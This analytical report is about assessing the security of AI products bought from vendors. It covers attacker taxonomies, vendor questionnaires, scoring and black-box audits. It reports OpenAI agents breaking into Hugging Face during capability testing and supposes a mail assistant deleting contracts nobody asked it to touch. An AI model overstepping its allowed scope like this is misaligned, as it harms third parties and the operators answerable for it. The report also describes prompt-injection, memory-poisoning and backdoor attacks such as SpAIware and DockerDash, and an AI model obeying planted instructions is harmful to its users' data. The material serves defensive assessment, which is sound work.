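Chu found that one OWASP label can cover attacks that need different defences. For example, "insecure plugin design" in an earlier OWASP list covered two different attacks. In the first, a tool server for the Postmark mail service secretly sent copies of users' mail to an attacker. In the second, a project file led GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. Chu recommends verifying components against a manifest for the Postmark attack and isolating tool output for the Copilot attack. The two also differ on the position axis, where the Postmark attack is a supply-chain attack and the Copilot attack is an indirect one.

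### Testing the one-point claim

In *AI lectures with Dr Brumley part 3 securing the AI attack surface*, the Bugcrowd post that sets out the three axes, Brumley writes, "Every attack worth knowing maps to one point on each of these axes." The words "worth knowing" make the claim hard to refute, since anyone could dismiss an attack that doesn't fit as not worth knowing. A fairer test would use attacks that the claim's supporters would surely consider worth knowing.

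One such attack is an exercise from 2020, which CyberDefenders describes. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The team's knowledge and its immediate goal both changed along the way:

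black-box, direct, privacy → grey-box, direct, integrity

The attacker's position can also change, as when someone plants a backdoor through a supplier and later types the trigger as a user. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

Brumley's own example, a vulnerability called DockerDash that was disclosed in February 2026, is hard to classify by position and has two possible goals. A researcher hid instructions in the label of a Docker image (a packaged program with its metadata). When a developer asked Docker's AI assistant about the image, the assistant followed the instructions. This let the attacker run code in the command-line product and extract data in the desktop product. The attack is indirect under the rule used here, because the assistant read the label as content during a task.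 But developers also install images as components, so another analyst could reasonably call this a supply-chain attack.

NIST's index also mixes the axes. It lists supply-chain attacks as a fifth heading beside availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, although the supply chain is a position and the other four are goals. For predictive AI, model poisoning therefore appears under three headings (availability, integrity and supply chain) with a different identifier each time, so a vendor who counted identifiers would count one method three times. This does not refute Brumley, because the index sorts methods, and a particular use of a method may still have one goal.

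These tests are consistent with the weaker claim that an analyst with a rule for borderline cases can usually place each step of an attack at one point on each axis. A whole attack may need to be described as a path through several cells.

### Attacker resources

Two attackers with the same knowledge, position and goal may differ greatly in money, people and time. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers by these resources into five categories. The lowest is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. Next come professionals looking for easy targets, then criminal groups and insiders, then routine operations by states with strong hacking abilities. The highest is a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

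Resources can change an attacker's chance of success without moving them to another cell. Gray Swan succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 4.5 with repeated attempts, so an attacker who can afford many accounts has much better odds than one with a single account. An attacker can also use money to gain knowledge, for instance by bribing an employee for the weights, which moves them from black-box to white-box. An assessor who rates an attack as unlikely should say how much funding they assumed the attacker had.

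RAND designed its categories for the theft of model weights. They are less useful for prompt injection, where someone with patience, a free account and a talent for writing deceptive text can be dangerous on an amateur's budget.

### Persistence

The axes also omit how long an attack lasts. In the SpAIware attack of September 2024, which Brumley describes, one visit to a malicious web page could write an instruction into ChatGPT's memory. In every later conversation, ChatGPT sent the user's messages to the attacker through the address of an image. SpAIware and EchoLeak are both indirect privacy attacks. Deleting the malicious email would remove the source of EchoLeak, but a SpAIware victim would keep losing data until someone cleared the memory, even if the victim never visited the page again.

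Chu's fourth dimension, persistence, separates a single interaction from a sustained campaign. Chu also classifies attacks by the delay between planting the attack and the harm:

- In an instantaneous attack, both happen within one call to the model.
- In a session-persistent attack, the harm comes later in the same session.
- In a cross-session attack, the attacker writes to the system's memory in one session and the harm comes in another.
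- In the last class, the delay doesn't depend on sessions, because the attack is in the weights or training data, or because the model's behaviour drifts without any planted text.

Cross-session attacks are hard to investigate because no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests the last two classes, so a vendor has no standard score to report for them.

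A persistent attacker and a lasting attack can each occur without the other, though Chu treats them as much the same thing. The attacker who wrote the SpAIware page had to act only once for the attack to last. Someone who sends a new malicious email every day is persistent even if none of the emails leaves anything behind. An assessor should separately record how often the attacker can try and how long a success lasts.

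Stored memory can also blur the distinction between direct and indirect attackers. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that uses ordinary queries to plant false records in an agent's memory and managed to plant them 98.2% of the time. If several users share that memory, a direct attacker can influence another user's session, which normally only an indirect attacker can do.

### Break-ins through ordinary software

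The position axis doesn't cover some attackers. A thief who uses a stolen password to copy weights from the vendor's server isn't using the product, planting content or altering a component. The other two axes still apply, since the goal is clearly privacy and the thief may have known nothing about the model beforehand. The kind of theft that RAND studied therefore falls largely outside the grid.

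NIST leaves such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, which is sensible as long as someone uses them. ATLAS covers part of the gap with tactics taken from ATT&CK, such as credential access and lateral movement (moving from one machine to another). An assessor can keep the grid for attacks on the model and add an ordinary security review of the servers, accounts and software around it. The reviewer should see the finished grid, because a break-in can turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one.

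### Incidents without an outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. No outsider had hijacked the agents, and OpenAI later attributed the break-in to them.

For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion like many others. The incident is harder to describe for OpenAI, or for a company that buys a product built on similar agents, because a threat model lists attackers and here the system itself did the damage. The goal axis is the hardest to apply, because it records the violation an adversary wants. OpenAI wanted test results, and its agents committed the violation while working on a task OpenAI had set.

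An assessor could treat the agent as the attacker and easily fill in its knowledge and position, but would have to guess in advance which of the four goals to choose. A human attacker's goal usually stays the same between attempts, which helps a defender predict what they will try. An agent's behaviour can change with the task, the tools and the instructions, and researchers disagree about whether agents have goals in the same sense.

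Other frameworks differ in how much they cover these cases. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an adversary. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) is a guide to security controls that builds on ATLAS. It focuses on adversaries but notes that accidental threats may have similar consequences and also need attention. The OWASP list for agents includes rogue agents that operate outside their intended scope, according to Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*.

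The simplest remedy is to add a row to the grid for harm without an outside attacker and treat the four goals as outcomes. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to free up space and it deletes signed contracts. The company loses access to its documents, which nobody wanted. Limited permissions, isolated test environments and backups would help, and the first two also limit the damage from prompt injection. A filter for hostile instructions would not help, because there were none. The assessor needs records of how often the agent takes actions that nobody requested to estimate the likelihood of such harm, because there is no attacker whose costs and motives can be weighed.

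### Whether analysts classify attacks alike

No published study seems to have tested whether assessors who use the three axes put the same attack in the same cell, or whether they find more threats than assessors who don't. There is some reason to doubt that they would agree on the cell, since researchers already classify tool poisoning differently. Huang and colleagues call it a form of indirect prompt injection, while Chu places it in the same layer as supply-chain attacks. The rule used here usually matches Chu's classification.

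The nearest evidence is a study of STRIDE. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 master's students who used STRIDE to analyse a software system. The students found about 1.8 valid threats per hour. About 81% of the threats they reported were correct, but they found only about 36% of the threats the researchers considered valid. At these rates, an analysis of a system with 50 real threats would find about 18 of them, miss about 32, and report about 4 false ones.

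Missed threats were a bigger problem than false ones. If two analysts each find 36% of the threats independently, together they find about 59% (1 − 0.64²). They would find fewer if both tend to overlook the same threats, which seems likely when they share a method and training. Experienced professionals might also do better than students. The study had no comparison group working without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the method helped. It also did not involve AI systems.

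A study of the three axes should correct for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors sort 100 attacks by position, and each labels 70 as indirect, 20 as direct and 10 as supply chain. If they assigned the labels at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of attacks on average. If they actually agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is

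κ = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. An agreement rate of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The case studies in ATLAS would be a convenient sample for such a test, because MITRE has already broken them into steps.

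## Writing vendor questions from the grid

A buyer with a finished grid knows which attackers matter for a product, but only the vendor knows most of the facts about the product's defences. Buyers usually collect these facts with a questionnaire. Several industry groups publish standard questionnaires, which save vendors from filling in a different form for every customer. These are a sensible starting point, but a buyer who wants evidence about a particular attacker will probably have to add questions.

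### The questionnaires in use

The Cloud Security Alliance released its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) on 23 June 2026. Either vendors or buyers can use it to assess a vendor, and it includes a section where vendors justify their answers and give evidence. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that it has 320 questions, based on 247 controls in 18 domains. Only 13 of those controls are in the model security domain, because the set also contains the alliance's general cloud controls. A few controls in other domains deal with AI attacks, including one on prompt injection.

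Shared Assessments publishes the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, which covers vendor risk in general. The 2026 edition came out on 19 September 2025 with new content on AI governance, including references to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, according to Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates*. It has more questions on AI but no new risk domains, according to *SIG 2026* by Mitratech, which licenses the SIG for its own software. The SIG comes in three sizes, which the anonymous website State of AI puts at 128, 627 and 1,936 questions, though these figures are unconfirmed. There seems to be no reliable public count of the AI questions.

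EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, or HECVAT, is free for colleges and universities, and its current version is 4.1.6. *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing such assessments, counts 321 questions in seven sections, 32 of them on AI. The AI section applies only to vendors that have AI features or plan to add them within 12 months. LiquidFiles, a vendor with no such features or plans, publishes its completed form in *HECVAT*, with every AI question marked "not applicable".

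FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (February 2024) accompanies a workbook for banks and other financial institutions. The buyer rates the purchase from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as its use of confidential data. The highest rating determines which of three sets of questions the vendor receives. The guide predates several of the attacks on AI assistants described earlier.

| Questionnaire | Version | Length | Questions on AI |
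|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | 1.1 (June 2026) | 320 | All concern AI systems, though many cover ordinary cloud security |
| SIG | 2026 (September 2025) | 128, 627 or 1,936, unconfirmed | Number unknown |
| HECVAT | 4.1.6 (2026) | 321, according to SaltyCloud | 32, according to SaltyCloud |
| FS-ISAC workbook | February 2024 | Depends on the level; the guide gives no total | All concern generative AI |

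### Sorting the HECVAT's AI questions

UpGuard (2026), which sells vendor-risk software, paraphrases the HECVAT's AI section as a checklist of 25 items. An assessor can sort these items with the following rule:

1. Keep an item only if the answer affects how easily an attacker could succeed, or how well the vendor could limit or investigate an attack.
2. Assign it to a position only if its wording limits it to attackers in that position.
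3. Assign it to a goal on the same basis.

The first step removes seven items, which cover the vendor's use of AI, its formal risk model, its risk policies, staff training, a plain-language description, alignment with a NIST framework, and checks on accuracy. The table shows the other 18.

| Position | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse | No single goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
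| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supply chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| No single position | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 18 |

No item specifies both a position and a goal, so none of the 12 cells has a question of its own. If we count more generously, and include an item in every cell that its wording doesn't rule out, supply-chain privacy gets the most items, with 15, and indirect misuse gets the fewest, with seven. Those seven are general measures, such as logs, off switches and minimum privileges, which apply to every cell.

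The empty indirect row is the most serious gap. The only item on prompt injection is about sanitising "user inputs". The mail assistant's vendor could filter everything employees type, truthfully say so, and still have no defence against instructions in an email.

The official wording may be somewhat better than the paraphrase. SaltyCloud's summary of the same section mentions trust boundaries between the model, its data sources and its plugins, which could help against an indirect attacker. Another assessor might also sort a few items differently. The item on adversarial training, for instance, mentions both poisoning and evasion, and counts here as integrity with no single position. But sorting it differently would not fill the indirect row.

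Buyers still need the HECVAT's other sections, on passwords, patching and network security, because they cover the ordinary break-ins that the grid leaves out. The questions below are meant to be added to a standard questionnaire.

### From data flows to questions

The buyer can write the additional questions in three steps:

1. Draw the product's data flows. For each flow, note who can write the content and where it could leave the organisation. A vendor that has completed the HECVAT should already have a diagram, because UpGuard's checklist includes one that traces data through every component.
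2. Go through the 12 cells and strike those that the product's design rules out, with the reason for each.
3. For every remaining cell, ask the vendor the same four things:
   - Is the product exposed to this attack?
   - What control exists?
   - What test supports the control, and against which attacker?
   - How will the buyer learn of a change or failure?

The exposure question comes first because a vendor may describe an impressive control for a part of the product that the attacker never touches. The test question covers attacker knowledge. The last question is necessary because a new model or tool can invalidate an old test result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* similarly tell auditors to verify that significant changes lead to new or updated assessments.

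Buyers should avoid questions that a vendor can answer with a plain "yes". According to SaltyCloud, vendors completing the HECVAT must elaborate on both positive and negative answers, and if they answer "no", they must explain what they do instead.

### One cell in full

In the mail assistant's indirect privacy cell, an outsider's email makes the assistant find a contract and send it to the attacker. The questions and answers below are invented examples.

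| Question | Weak answer | Sufficient answer | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| What content from outsiders can reach the model, and how could data leave? | "We encrypt all customer data." | "The model receives emails, attachments and shared documents. Data could leave in sent mail or in links. Our software never loads links automatically." | Data-flow diagram |
| What stops planted text from sending our data out? | "We instruct the model to ignore hidden commands." | "The mail server holds every message to a new address until the employee has seen the exact text and recipient. We also filter incoming mail, but don't rely on the filter alone." | Mail-server rules and design description |
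| Who tested this, what did they know, and how often did they succeed? | "An independent test found no critical issues." | "In September an outside firm tested version 4.2. It knew our controls and made 40 attempts in each of 25 scenarios. Data left in two scenarios, and we have since fixed both and had the firm test them again." | Test report, including the failures |
| How will we learn of a change or a leak? | "We publish release notes." | "We give 30 days' notice of a new model or tool and repeat the test before release. We report a confirmed leak within 72 hours." | Contract clause and change log |

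All four weak answers could be true. Encryption protects stored mail from a thief, but the vendor's software has to decrypt the mail before the model can read it. An independent test with no critical findings may have covered only the login page and the servers. The sufficient answer on testing reports two failures, which makes it more useful to the buyer than a claim of no failures that omits the number of attempts.

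### Six more cells

The table applies the same four questions to six other cells, in a shorter form.

| Cell | Questions | Weak answer | Sufficient answer | Supporting document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, privacy | Can an employee reach files they have no right to open? What checks this? Who tested it with an ordinary account? How soon would you report a failure? | "We trained the model to protect confidential files." | "The document store checks the employee's own permissions on every search. Our testers used a junior account to request 200 restricted files and received none. We report failures within 72 hours." | Access-control design and test log |
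| Direct, availability | Can one employee use up our monthly allowance? What caps apply? How did they perform against prompts written to prolong reasoning? Who gets an alert? | "Our service scales automatically." | "Each response stops at 8,000 tokens and each account has a daily limit. In our test with such prompts, one account used 1% of the allowance before it reached the limit. Your administrator gets an alert at half the limit and notice of any change to it." | Settings and load-test results |
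| Indirect, integrity | Can an email put a false fact into an answer? How could an employee notice? Did testers plant false statements as well as commands? Will you tell us if the check changes? | "We block hidden instructions." | "Yes, it can. We show the source of any bank details and warn the employee if they differ from your supplier list. Testers who knew this planted 50 false account numbers, and 47 triggered the warning. We give 30 days' notice of changes." | Test report, including the three failures |
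| Indirect, misuse | Can an email make the assistant write to other people? What limits this? Did the testers know the limits? How would we find out? | "The model refuses to write phishing messages." | "The mail server holds any message to a new address or to more than three people until the employee approves it. Testers who knew this got one phishing message out in 100 attempts. Your administrator gets an alert about unusual sending." | Mail-server rules, test report and sample alert |
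| Supply chain, privacy | Which packages can read our mail? What would stop an altered one? Have you rehearsed this? How soon would you tell us? | "We use only trusted libraries." | "The attached list gives every package and version. Our servers can connect only to approved addresses. When we altered a package to copy test mail elsewhere, this rule stopped it. We report compromised packages within 24 hours." | Bill of materials, network rules and rehearsal report |
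| Supply chain, integrity | Who can change the model's weights? How do you check a new version? What would the check miss? Will you tell us before the model changes? | "We use a leading model provider." | "The provider requires two people to approve any change. Before we adopt a new version, we compare 300 supplier recommendations with the names swapped. This would miss a trigger that isn't in our test. We give 30 days' notice." | Provider's written statement, test results and version log |

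"Our service scales automatically" shouldn't reassure a company that pays for usage, because automatic scaling could increase its bill. The weak answer on indirect integrity also fails to address the threat, because a false account number isn't an instruction. For the last cell, a vendor that admits its check has limits is more credible than one that promises the model has no backdoor.

### Who has to answer

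The vendor can't answer every question from its own knowledge. Bregkou lists five roles in the alliance's framework, and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) stresses that these roles often share responsibility for security. The table applies them to the mail assistant.

| Role | Who this is | What they have to account for |
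|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trains and hosts the closed model | Training data, access to the weights, changes to the model |
| Orchestrated service provider | A platform between the vendor and the model, if there is one | Which model receives each request, and what the platform stores |
| Application provider | The vendor | System prompt, retrieval, filters, tool permissions, tests of the whole product |
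| Cloud service provider | The owner of the servers | Physical security, and separation between customers |
| AI customer | The buyer | Employees' permissions, the features it switches on, its response to alerts |

A vendor that says its model provider handles security has answered only part of the question. The provider doesn't decide which emails the vendor's software puts in the context window, or whether the assistant may send mail without approval. The vendor, in turn, can't inspect the provider's training data.

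The buyer usually has no contract with the model provider, so these questions have to go through the vendor:

- Which companies receive our mail or text derived from it, and what does each do with it?
- Does the model provider keep our prompts or train on them, and for how long does it keep them?
- Can the provider change the model without changing its name, and do you log every version?
- Which safeguards does the provider run, which do you run, and which were switched on during your tests?
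- What separates our data from other customers' data on shared machines?
- How soon does each supplier have to tell you about an incident, and how soon will you tell us?

ProcessUnity planned a question similar to the one about versions for a new AI section of its commercial questionnaire in March 2026. The question about incidents matters because notification delays add up. If the provider has 72 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor then has 72 hours to tell the buyer, the buyer may not hear about an incident for six days.

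The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise customers to get the provider's audit report, look for gaps that affect their own use, and raise any concerns. The buyer should also check its own file permissions before switching the assistant on. If a permissions mistake lets every employee open the salary file, the assistant can quote it to any of them who asks without breaking those permissions.

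### Scoring the answers

To compare vendors, or to decide which answers to follow up, the buyer can score each cell for damage and evidence. Damage runs from 1 to 3, for the low, medium and high ratings in the grid. Evidence runs from 0 to 3:

| Evidence | What the vendor has supplied |
|---|---|
| 0 | No answer, an unsupported claim, or a test in which the control performed unacceptably |
| 1 | A document that describes the control, but no test against this kind of attacker |
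| 2 | The vendor's own test against this kind of attacker, with the version, the number of attempts and the number of successes |
| 3 | The same from an independent tester on the current version, plus a commitment to report changes and failures |

The buyer should decide what success rate is unacceptable before reading the results. Otherwise a vendor could earn a 3 for a thorough report on a control that hardly works.

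The formula is

remaining concern = damage × (3 − evidence)

Suppose the vendor has documented its mail-server rule for the indirect privacy attack but never tested it. Damage is 3 and evidence is 1, so the remaining concern is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6. For the direct availability attack, suppose the company negotiates a flat fee with no monthly allowance, which reduces the damage from medium to low. If the vendor only assures the buyer that its service scales, evidence is 0 and the remaining concern is 1 × (3 − 0) = 3. The buyer would follow up on the privacy attack first.

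The formula leaves out likelihood, so a rare attack can get the maximum score of 9. This prevents a buyer from excusing missing evidence with an optimistic guess about attackers. When two cells have the same score, the buyer can deal with the more likely attack first.

### The objection to multiplying ranks

The formula treats ranks as if they were quantities. A damage rating of 3 means more damage than a rating of 1, but not necessarily three times as much. Moving from no evidence to a written description may also reduce the risk much less than moving from a description to a test.

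Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known version of this objection in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that tables combining a rank for likelihood with a rank for severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If the likely events tend to be the mild ones, decisions based on such a table can be worse than random.

The same thing can happen with the formula for remaining concern. Suppose medium damage means a loss of €20,000 and high damage means €1,000,000. Suppose also that the chance of a loss within a year is 50% with evidence of 0 and 10% with evidence of 2. Compare two cells of the mail assistant:

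- Supply-chain availability has damage 2 and evidence 0. Its score is 2 × 3 = 6, and its expected loss is 50% of €20,000, or €10,000.
- Indirect integrity has damage 3 and evidence 2. Its score is 3 × 1 = 3, and its expected loss is 10% of €1,000,000, or €100,000.

The cell with half the score has ten times the expected loss. The buyer could fix this example by labelling the damage levels 1, 10 and 100, but any other increasing numbers would be just as legitimate and could rank the cells differently. Estimating the actual probabilities and losses in money would avoid the problem, but few buyers have the data.

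Adding up the cell scores would make matters worse, because good answers about minor attacks could offset a missing answer about a serious one.

### A minimum for each cell

A buyer can avoid the arithmetic by setting a minimum level of evidence for each cell. For example, high damage might require an evidence level of at least 2 and medium damage at least 1, with no minimum for low damage. This rule uses only the order of the ranks, so it doesn't matter how far apart they are.

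| Cell | Damage | Evidence | Remaining concern | Minimum evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, privacy | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | Fails |
| Indirect, integrity | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Passes |
| Direct, availability | 1 | 0 | 3 | None | Passes |
| Supply chain, availability | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Fails |
| Supply chain, integrity | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 | Fails |

If a cell fails, the buyer can ask for better evidence, reduce the exposure, or accept the risk and record who accepted it. For the indirect privacy attack, the company might switch off sending and automatic link loading until the vendor has tested its controls.

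Some existing questionnaires work similarly. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) describes a feature that lets buyers mark items as "non-negotiable" and view them together. FS-ISAC bases its choice of questions on the highest of five risk ratings, so low ratings in four areas can't offset a high one in the fifth.

With a minimum, a disagreement between two assessors over whether a test deserves a 1 or a 2 can decide whether the cell passes. Supply-chain integrity may also fail for nearly every product built on a closed model, because backdoors are so hard to rule out. A buyer who rejected every such product would have few left to choose from. It is more practical to record an exception and limit the damage, for example by having someone compare the suppliers independently before a large purchase.

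The minimum is therefore better for deciding whether to buy. The multiplied score is still a quick way to rank the failed cells, as long as nobody reads a 6 as twice the risk of a 3.

### A shorter set for a low-risk purchase

Four questions for each of the mail assistant's 12 cells make 48. Asking about changes and failures once for the whole product brings this down to 37, but that is still too many for a minor purchase.

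Buyers have several ways to shorten a questionnaire. ACLU's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) applies only if a product has generative features that the customer can't disable completely. The HECVAT offers a "high risk" score for a lighter evaluation. FS-ISAC's lowest level, intended mainly for research or educational use, includes basic questions about security and the vendor's suppliers but leaves model validation and vulnerability management to the higher levels.

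A buyer who shortens a questionnaire by topic may remove every question about one kind of attacker without noticing. To avoid this, the buyer can cut goals but keep all three positions. For each position, they choose the cell where an attack would do the most damage and ask the exposure question first. If the product isn't exposed, they check whether the design also rules out the other goals for that position, and then ask only whether the vendor will tell them before that changes.

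Suppose the company wants a tool that rewrites its marketing texts. Employees paste in a draft, and the tool returns a new version. It can't search, open files or send anything.

- For the direct position, the worst case is another customer of the same service who gets the tool to reveal the company's unpublished drafts. The buyer asks all four questions.
- For the indirect position, the buyer asks whether the tool reads anything that the employee didn't paste in, and whether the vendor will give notice before it does. A draft could still contain a stranger's text, but the most that text could do is spoil a draft that the employee is about to read.
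- For the supply chain, the worst case is an altered package that copies the drafts. The buyer asks all four questions here too.

That makes ten questions. If the vendor later adds web search, the buyer has to ask the remaining questions about the indirect position before anyone switches it on.

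## How far vendor answers can be trusted

The scoring above gives no credit for an unsupported "yes" because vendors can be wrong even when they answer in good faith, as most probably do. Whoever fills in the form may work in sales, for example, and not know how the product handles retrieved mail. Nobody seems to know how often this happens, because the best-known surveys record buyers' opinions of vendors' answers without checking whether the answers are true.

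### What buyers think of the answers

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* surveyed 154 people who manage vendor risk. In 81% of their programmes, at least three quarters of vendors passed the questionnaire with no exceptions. Yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors met the requirements, and 34% believed the answers. Respondents who used long questionnaires were no more trusting than those who used short ones.

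The sample was not random. RiskRecon recruited many of the respondents at its own workshops and offered gift cards, and about two thirds worked in financial services. RiskRecon also sells security ratings, which buyers can use alongside or instead of questionnaires, so it benefits if buyers distrust questionnaires.

In RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, only 4% of 112 respondents (four or five people) were highly confident that vendors' answers matched reality. The earlier figure of 14% was about whether vendors met requirements, not whether their answers were accurate, so the two figures don't show a fall in confidence.

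Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* (2026) had a much larger sample of 1,465 and a more positive result, with 53% of respondents rating their assessments as very effective. But only 49% said their organisations measure effectiveness. On average, 27% of suppliers never returned the questionnaire. ProcessUnity, which published the full results, sells products for this kind of assessment.

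Insurers might have better data, because they hold both a customer's answers and any later claims. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, by Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, examines the security controls covered in 24 British and American insurers' application forms, which applicants complete themselves. It studies only the forms' questions, so it can't show whether applicants answered truthfully or whether their answers predicted losses. Applicants do have a reason to be careful. According to Reed Smith's *What to remember when completing a cyber insurance application* (2023), an insurer's lawyers are certain to reread the application after a claim, and misstatements might block coverage.

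None of this evidence gives an error rate for questionnaire answers, and none of it is specific to AI. To find one, researchers would have to check a sample of answers against the vendors' systems. Answers about AI could well be less accurate than average, since vendors depend on their model providers for many of the facts, but that is a guess.

### What a "yes" is worth

Without a measured error rate, a buyer can still work out how much a "yes" would be worth under different assumptions. Suppose 60% of vendors have a particular control, such as a rule that holds outgoing mail to new addresses. When a buyer asks about it, 95% of the vendors that have it say yes, and so do 50% of the vendors that don't. Out of 1,000 vendors, 570 truthfully say yes and 200 wrongly say yes. The probability that a vendor who says yes has the control is

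570 / (570 + 200) ≈ 74%

The "yes" has raised the buyer's estimate that the vendor has the control from 60% to 74%. A "no" would have been more informative, lowering the estimate to 13%, because only 30 of the 230 vendors who say no have the control.

Asking again in different words adds very little, because whatever caused the first wrong answer will probably cause a second one. Suppose 98% of the 570 truthful vendors say yes again, and so do 90% of the other 200. The probability that a vendor's yes is true rises only from about 74% to about 76%.

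Now suppose the buyer asks instead for a log that shows the mail server holding a set of test messages. Of the 570 vendors with the control, 80% can supply one. Of the 200 without it, only 5% manage to send something convincing. The probability for a vendor that supplies the log is

456 / (456 + 10) ≈ 98%

For a vendor that says yes but can't supply the log, it falls to 114 / (114 + 190), or about 38%, which is lower than before the buyer asked anything.

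The calculation is simpler in odds. The buyer starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and for each response multiplies them by how many times as often vendors with the control give it as vendors without the control. That ratio is 95/50 = 1.9 for the first yes, 98/90 ≈ 1.1 for the second, and 80/5 = 16 for the log. Evidence changes the estimate more than another answer does because a vendor without the control finds evidence much harder to produce than a yes.

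The 98% is only the probability that the control exists. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute similarly point out that, in ordinary security, a vendor may truthfully say it manages vulnerabilities but not manage them well enough to protect the buyer.

### Policies, certificates and tests

Vendors often attach documents to their answers, and some of these have little to do with the attacker in the question.

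| Evidence | What it shows | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What the vendor wants its staff to do | None, until there is proof that staff follow it |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm's opinion of the vendor's security controls | Mainly people who break into servers or accounts, and staff who abuse their access |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor has an organised process for managing AI risks | None in particular |
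| Red-team report | What the testers managed to do | Those whose knowledge, position and goal the testers copied |
| Buyer's own test | How the product behaves in the buyer's own configuration | Direct and indirect attackers with black-box or grey-box knowledge |

SOC 2 reports come in two types. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, while Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period of months. In both, the vendor describes the system and may leave its own suppliers out of scope, so a buyer should check whether the description covers the AI product and the model host. A good SOC 2 report is useful evidence about the ordinary break-ins that the grid doesn't cover, but it is evidence about planted emails only if it lists controls that deal with them.

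An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is even less direct evidence of how a product withstands attack. The certifier checks that the company assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. In principle, a vendor could do all of this properly, decide to accept the risk of prompt injection, and sell an assistant that follows instructions in any email. A certificate alone therefore can't earn more than a 1 for any cell in the scoring scheme above.

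The buyer's own test can be fairly simple. To test the mail assistant, the company sets up a mailbox with a fake contract in it, emails it planted instructions from an outside address, and counts how often the contract leaks. This also tests the company's own settings, which the vendor's testers never saw. But the company's staff are probably less skilled than a professional attacker.

### Reading a red-team report

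Red-team reports vary more in value than the other documents. "Our red team found no successful attacks" could describe a month of work by experts who knew the defences, or an afternoon of testing through the chat window. A buyer needs to find out the testers' knowledge, position and goal to tell which attackers the result covers.

The number of attempts also matters. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent and typical of the attacker's). With no successes in 300, the upper limit is about 1%.

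The report should also give the product version and say which safeguards were on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a proposal for "audit cards", which would record such details, including the auditor's level of access, in a standard form. A buyer should ask for every test from the past year, since a vendor that commissioned three could share only the best result.

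### Whether black-box tests are enough

Even a complete report may miss weaknesses that testers with more access would have found. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give several reasons why auditors need more than the ability to query a system:

- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a failure that needs an unusual input, such as a backdoor.
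- Auditors can't test the parts separately. If a filter blocks every attack, they learn nothing about what the model would do when an attack gets past the filter.
- A developer who knows the test can correct the model's output on the test cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

White-box access gives auditors more methods. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To check whether a model panders to a user's politics, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander than finding no signs of it in conversations. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model to see whether harmful abilities that the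 developer tried to remove come back.

Casper and colleagues also recommend what they call outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. Without this access, even an auditor with full access to the weights can't look for poisoned documents in the training data.

Casper and colleagues wrote that white-box algorithms produce stronger attacks, though they acknowledged that black-box methods were competitive against language models and recommended using both kinds of method because they find different failures. In Hofer and colleagues' later experiments on agents, a black-box search beat a gradient attack. Casper and colleagues' arguments about filters and training data don't depend on gradients, so these newer results don't weaken them.

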